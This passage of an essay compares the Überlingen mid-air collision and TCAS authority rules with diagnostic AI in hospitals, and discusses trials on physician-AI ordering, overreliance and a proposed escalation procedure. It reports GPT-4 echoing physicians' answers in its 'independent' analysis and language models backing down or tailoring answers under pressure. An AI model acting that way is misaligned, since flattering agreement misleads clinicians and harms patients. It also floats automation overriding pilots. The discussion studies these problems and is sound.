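| 36 | The Tupolev crew hear "Climb, climb" and the Boeing crew hear "Descend, descend" |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | The Boeing crew hear "Increase descent" |
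| 13 | The Boeing crew report their descent by radio, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 8 | The Tupolev crew hear "Increase climb" |

The Boeing crew followed the machine and the Tupolev crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. All 71 people died.

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on this flight and sat behind the other pilots, noticed the contradiction and pointed out that the system said "climb". The captain, a qualified CRM instructor, answered, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?" When the system strengthened its command, he repeated that it said "climb". The BFU investigators concluded that he wasn't assertive enough to make the captain reconsider, and that the authority gradient in the cockpit was steep.

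The controller's plan and the machines' plan could each have separated the aircraft. Each crew followed half of a different plan:

| Whose instructions the crews follow | Tupolev | Boeing | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the controller's | Descends | Stays level | Grows |
| Only the machines' | Climbs | Descends | Grows |
| The controller's in one aircraft, the machine's in the other | Descends | Descends | Stays close to zero |

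TCAS can reverse its commands if a crew does the opposite. But the altitude gap must first exceed 100 feet in the new direction, and these two aircraft were descending almost together. The designers restricted reversals because frequent ones would make crews stop trusting the system.

### How the rule became clear

The investigators thought it understandable that the captain considered his decision correct. Guidance on whether to follow TCAS or the controller was inconsistent. In 1997 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had issued training guidance that told pilots to follow the resolution advisory if a controller's instruction contradicted it. ICAO (2002) later reminded governments of this guidance. But ICAO's operating procedures left pilots their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict, and the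 manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual gave controllers' instructions the highest priority in one passage and prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command in another.

Two airliners had nearly collided over Japan in January 2001 after a similar conflict between a controller and TCAS. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes how the agency strengthened its procedures after the report on that incident, while the German investigation was still under way. Under the amended wording (ICAO, 2003), pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may refuse only if following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take precedence over the advisory.

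Pilots don't always obey even a clear rule. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* used radar data from nine million flight hours to check how pilots responded to resolution advisories. It classified only 38% as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots did not follow the command or flew in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international controllers' federation IFATCA, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34%. Some pilots were responding late, because compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the command, but even then pilots flew almost a third of the commands incorrectly. The reasons can't be determined from radar data. The full report, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), adds that some aircraft fly every day with TCAS out of service or set to give traffic advisories only.

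### Why a diagnosis is different

TCAS should take priority partly because it has better information than the people it overrules. According to FlightGlobal, the controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate. A pilot looking out of the window may spot the wrong aircraft, so the pilots' federation IFALPA advises crews to follow the TCAS command even when they believe they can see the other aircraft. A doctor, by contrast, often has information that a diagnostic AI lacks, such as how ill the patient looks.

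TCAS also has a narrow task, which is to measure distance and altitude and choose between climbing and descending. An unnecessary climb usually does little harm, while an unnecessary blood thinner can kill. A pilot has no time to gather more evidence, but a doctor can often order a scan before choosing a treatment.

Disobeying a collision-avoidance command is especially dangerous because the two aircraft's escape maneuvers are coordinated. A pilot who flies against the command may cancel out the other crew's escape, even if his own plan was reasonable. When a doctor overrules an AI's diagnosis, usually no other patient's treatment depends on the doctor obeying it.

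A language model may also adjust its answer to suit the doctor's opinion, whereas TCAS doesn't adjust its calculations to suit the captain's. A rule that gave the model's answer priority could then give priority to the doctor's own first guess.

A hospital could still borrow the two levels. An AI could offer most of its advice as information and reserve a hard stop for a few dangers that software can check reliably, such as a prescription for a drug on the patient's allergy list. The doctor would need a way to override the stop, because the list might be wrong.

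### Crew training for machines

Shively, Lachter and colleagues at NASA Ames and San José State University propose a more flexible approach in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)* (2018). They apply to automation the skills that airlines teach human crews. They want pilots and machines to be able to question each other, and crews to set up "working agreements" before a flight. These agreements specify who does what in a given situation, including when the automation should raise a concern.

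A working agreement could let the automation follow a planned route by itself but require it to alert the pilot to a hazard. The agreement could also set a minimum benefit for suggesting a route change, so that the automation doesn't interrupt whenever the wind shifts slightly. If the pilot strayed far from the flight plan without a plausible explanation, the automation might contact air traffic control or the airline's dispatchers. In extreme cases, it might take control of the aircraft.

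Under the proposal, a pilot could also enter a possible course of action on a "scratch pad", and the automation would estimate its risk, fuel use and arrival time. When the automation made its own suggestion, it would give its reasons and list the alternatives it had considered. A doctor could use a similar tool to ask what would happen if a diagnosis were wrong, instead of asking whether the AI agrees.

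The paper reports no experiment, so it offers design ideas without evidence that they work. Shively and colleagues also leave open how to make a person listen, and how a machine could tell that a pilot is overloaded without adding to the load. They assume that automation wouldn't be afraid to speak up, which is true of language models. But these models often drop an objection under pressure, so a working agreement for them would also have to cover when they may back down.

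### Whether the AI or the physician goes first

The trial in which GPT-4 repeated physicians' diagnoses in its "independent" analysis compared having the AI give its opinion first with having the physician do so. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Of these, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources such as PubMed, and then pasted their answers into the system with the case. The system could then produce a table comparing the physician's diagnoses with its own, with a critique of each diagnosis.

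Two physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from:

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's summary gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median.)

Physicians scored higher with the AI in either order than with conventional resources. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 16 points. Neither group did significantly better or worse than the AI alone.

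These results don't show that physicians should let the AI go first. The AI was usually right, and the researchers planted no errors, so physicians who relied on it mostly benefited. Answering first is supposed to protect people when the advice is wrong, and this trial had few such cases.

The second-opinion group also differed in more than the order. Its physicians committed to an answer, but the AI then saw that answer. The AI's suggested next steps included all of the physician's in 52% of sampled cases when it had seen them and 24% when it had not. A procedure can protect one partner's independence, or both:

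| Procedure | Physician answers without the AI's influence | AI answers without the physician's influence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI answers first and the physician reads it | No | Yes |
| The physician answers first and pastes the answer into the AI | Yes | No |
| Both answer separately, then compare | Yes | Yes |

The trial compared the procedures in the first two rows. The procedure in the last row would be easy to build. The software would store the physician's answer, send the AI only the case, and then show the physician both answers. Keeping the physician's answer out of the AI's input is safer than asking the AI to ignore it.

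Physicians who answered first seemed to take a little longer, at 688 seconds per case against 631, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A third of them never asked the AI anything further, compared with 11% of those who saw its analysis first. All of them still revised something in their answers, so a short exchange didn't mean they ignored the advice.

### Committing before seeing advice

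In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos published the best-known test of making people commit first. They studied "cognitive forcing", interface designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. One design asked people for their own decision before showing the AI's, while others made them wait for the advice or request it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

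In several later studies, clinicians who answered before seeing advice often kept their own answers, whether right or wrong. But none of those studies had a comparison group that saw the same advice from the start, so the clinicians might have resisted it just as often without answering first.

If committing to an answer first does make people more stubborn, they will also reject more of the AI's valid corrections. In the example team from the mathematical model, only the AI is right in 21.25% of cases and only the person in 11.25%, a ratio of about 1.9. If the AI never yields, committing first therefore improves the team's accuracy only if it raises RSR (how often people keep a right answer) by more than about 1.9 points for every point it lowers RAIR (how often they accept a correction). If the AI and the person were equally accurate, a one-point gain in RSR would offset a one-point loss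 in RAIR.

Recording a first answer also lets the doctor see that an AI's agreement came from a separate analysis, and lets the hospital count how often the doctor and the AI were each right when they disagreed. A hospital might require a first answer only where these benefits are worth the delay, for example before a treatment that could be fatal if the diagnosis is wrong.

### Speaking up with a machine's support

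At Überlingen, the copilot challenged his captain by quoting the machine. People may find this easier than voicing their own doubts, since they can't be blamed as personally if the machine is wrong.

In *Human-AI teaming: leveraging transactive memory and speaking up for enhanced team effectiveness*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern by filming 180 intensive-care physicians and nurses in 45 teams of four at a Swiss hospital. Each team treated a simulated patient with a heart attack, multiple injuries or septic shock. The AI was a ventilator that adjusted itself to the patient's breathing, so it didn't suggest diagnoses or challenge the team's decisions. All participants had worked with it for at least six months.

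The researchers coded 9,850 events and examined what people did immediately after getting information from the ventilator or from a colleague. They counted someone as speaking up if they contradicted what the team was saying or doing. In the table, a score above 1.96 means the behaviour followed more often than chance would predict, and a score below −1.96 means it followed less often.

| What happened next | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
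|---|---|---|
| Speaking up, after consulting the ventilator | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Speaking up, after consulting a colleague | −2.06 | −1.92 |
| A new hypothesis, after consulting the ventilator | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| A new hypothesis, after consulting a colleague | −2.68 | −3.03 |

In the better teams, people tended to object or propose a new explanation after consulting the ventilator, but were less likely than chance to do either after consulting a colleague. Overall, they didn't consult the ventilator or speak up more often than the other teams.

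The study can't show that consulting the ventilator made anyone speak up, because the researchers didn't assign some teams to consult it and others not to. Staff may have looked at it when the patient was getting worse, and that decline may have prompted the objection. More skilled teams may also have understood the readings better. The scores for colleagues may be low because one question to a colleague often leads to another, which makes an objection less likely to be the next event.

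The researchers also did not report how often the objections were right. Bienefeld and colleagues also warn that people who get used to hiding behind the technology may stop voicing equally valid doubts that no machine supports.

### A two-challenge rule for an AI

Hospitals have adapted the two-challenge rule from aviation so that a nurse whose warnings fail can go to someone more senior. An AI system could follow a similar procedure, proposed below, though none of the studies described here tests it.

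Take the man with chest pain whose doctor suspects a heart attack and is about to order blood thinners:

| Step | What the system does | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| State | Names the danger and the action to avoid | "This could be a torn aorta. Hold the blood thinners until a scan rules it out." |
| Restate with evidence | Adds the findings behind the warning | "The pain runs through to his back, and his blood pressure differs between his arms." |
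| Refer | Sends the case to a third person and informs the doctor | "The senior emergency doctor now has this case for urgent review." |

The doctor could end the process at any step by supplying new facts, such as a scan showing an intact aorta. Repeating the diagnosis more firmly wouldn't end it. In an emergency too urgent for a review, the doctor could proceed and record the reason.

A language model shouldn't be able to cancel its own warning just because the doctor disagrees. Models often object and then back down, so telling one to object twice might only delay this. Separate software could keep the warning open until the doctor enters new evidence or a third person decides.

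The investigation of the Überlingen collision offers a precedent for this kind of persistence. A spoken conflict alarm sounded once in the Zurich control room, 32 seconds before the collision, and nobody noticed it. Although it probably came too late to help, the BFU investigators recommended that such alarms continue until the controller acknowledges them. But acknowledging an alarm only proves that someone heard it. A doctor can click a warning away without reading it, so the proposal is to ask for a reason.

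The third person also needs some independence, because a junior pharmacist may defer to a senior doctor and a tired consultant may defer to the AI. The reviewer should have the authority to stop the treatment and look at the patient's findings before reading either opinion. If the record leaves out a crucial fact, the reviewer may have to see the patient.

The main cost is extra alarms. Suppose the AI objects to 50 treatment decisions, of which 10 are dangerous and 40 are sound:

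| | Dangerous decisions | Sound decisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI objects | 10 | 40 |
| Doctor changes course after the first objection | 5 | 4 |
| Doctor changes course after the second | 2 | 3 |
| Third person reviews | 3 | 33 |

The reviewer has to examine 36 cases for a chance to stop three dangerous decisions, or 12 cases for each one. At ten minutes per case, all 36 take six hours. Doctors also abandon seven sound decisions in the process. This does little harm if they only order an extra scan, but it could be serious if they delay urgent treatment. Frequent false alarms may also lead doctors to dismiss justified alarms.

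A hospital could reduce the burden by letting the AI refer a case only when the possible harm is severe and a further test could settle the question. It could also run the AI in the background for a few months before showing doctors any warnings. Staff would count the cases the AI would have referred and check what happened to those patients. This would show roughly how many reviewers the hospital needed, but not how doctors would respond to the warnings.
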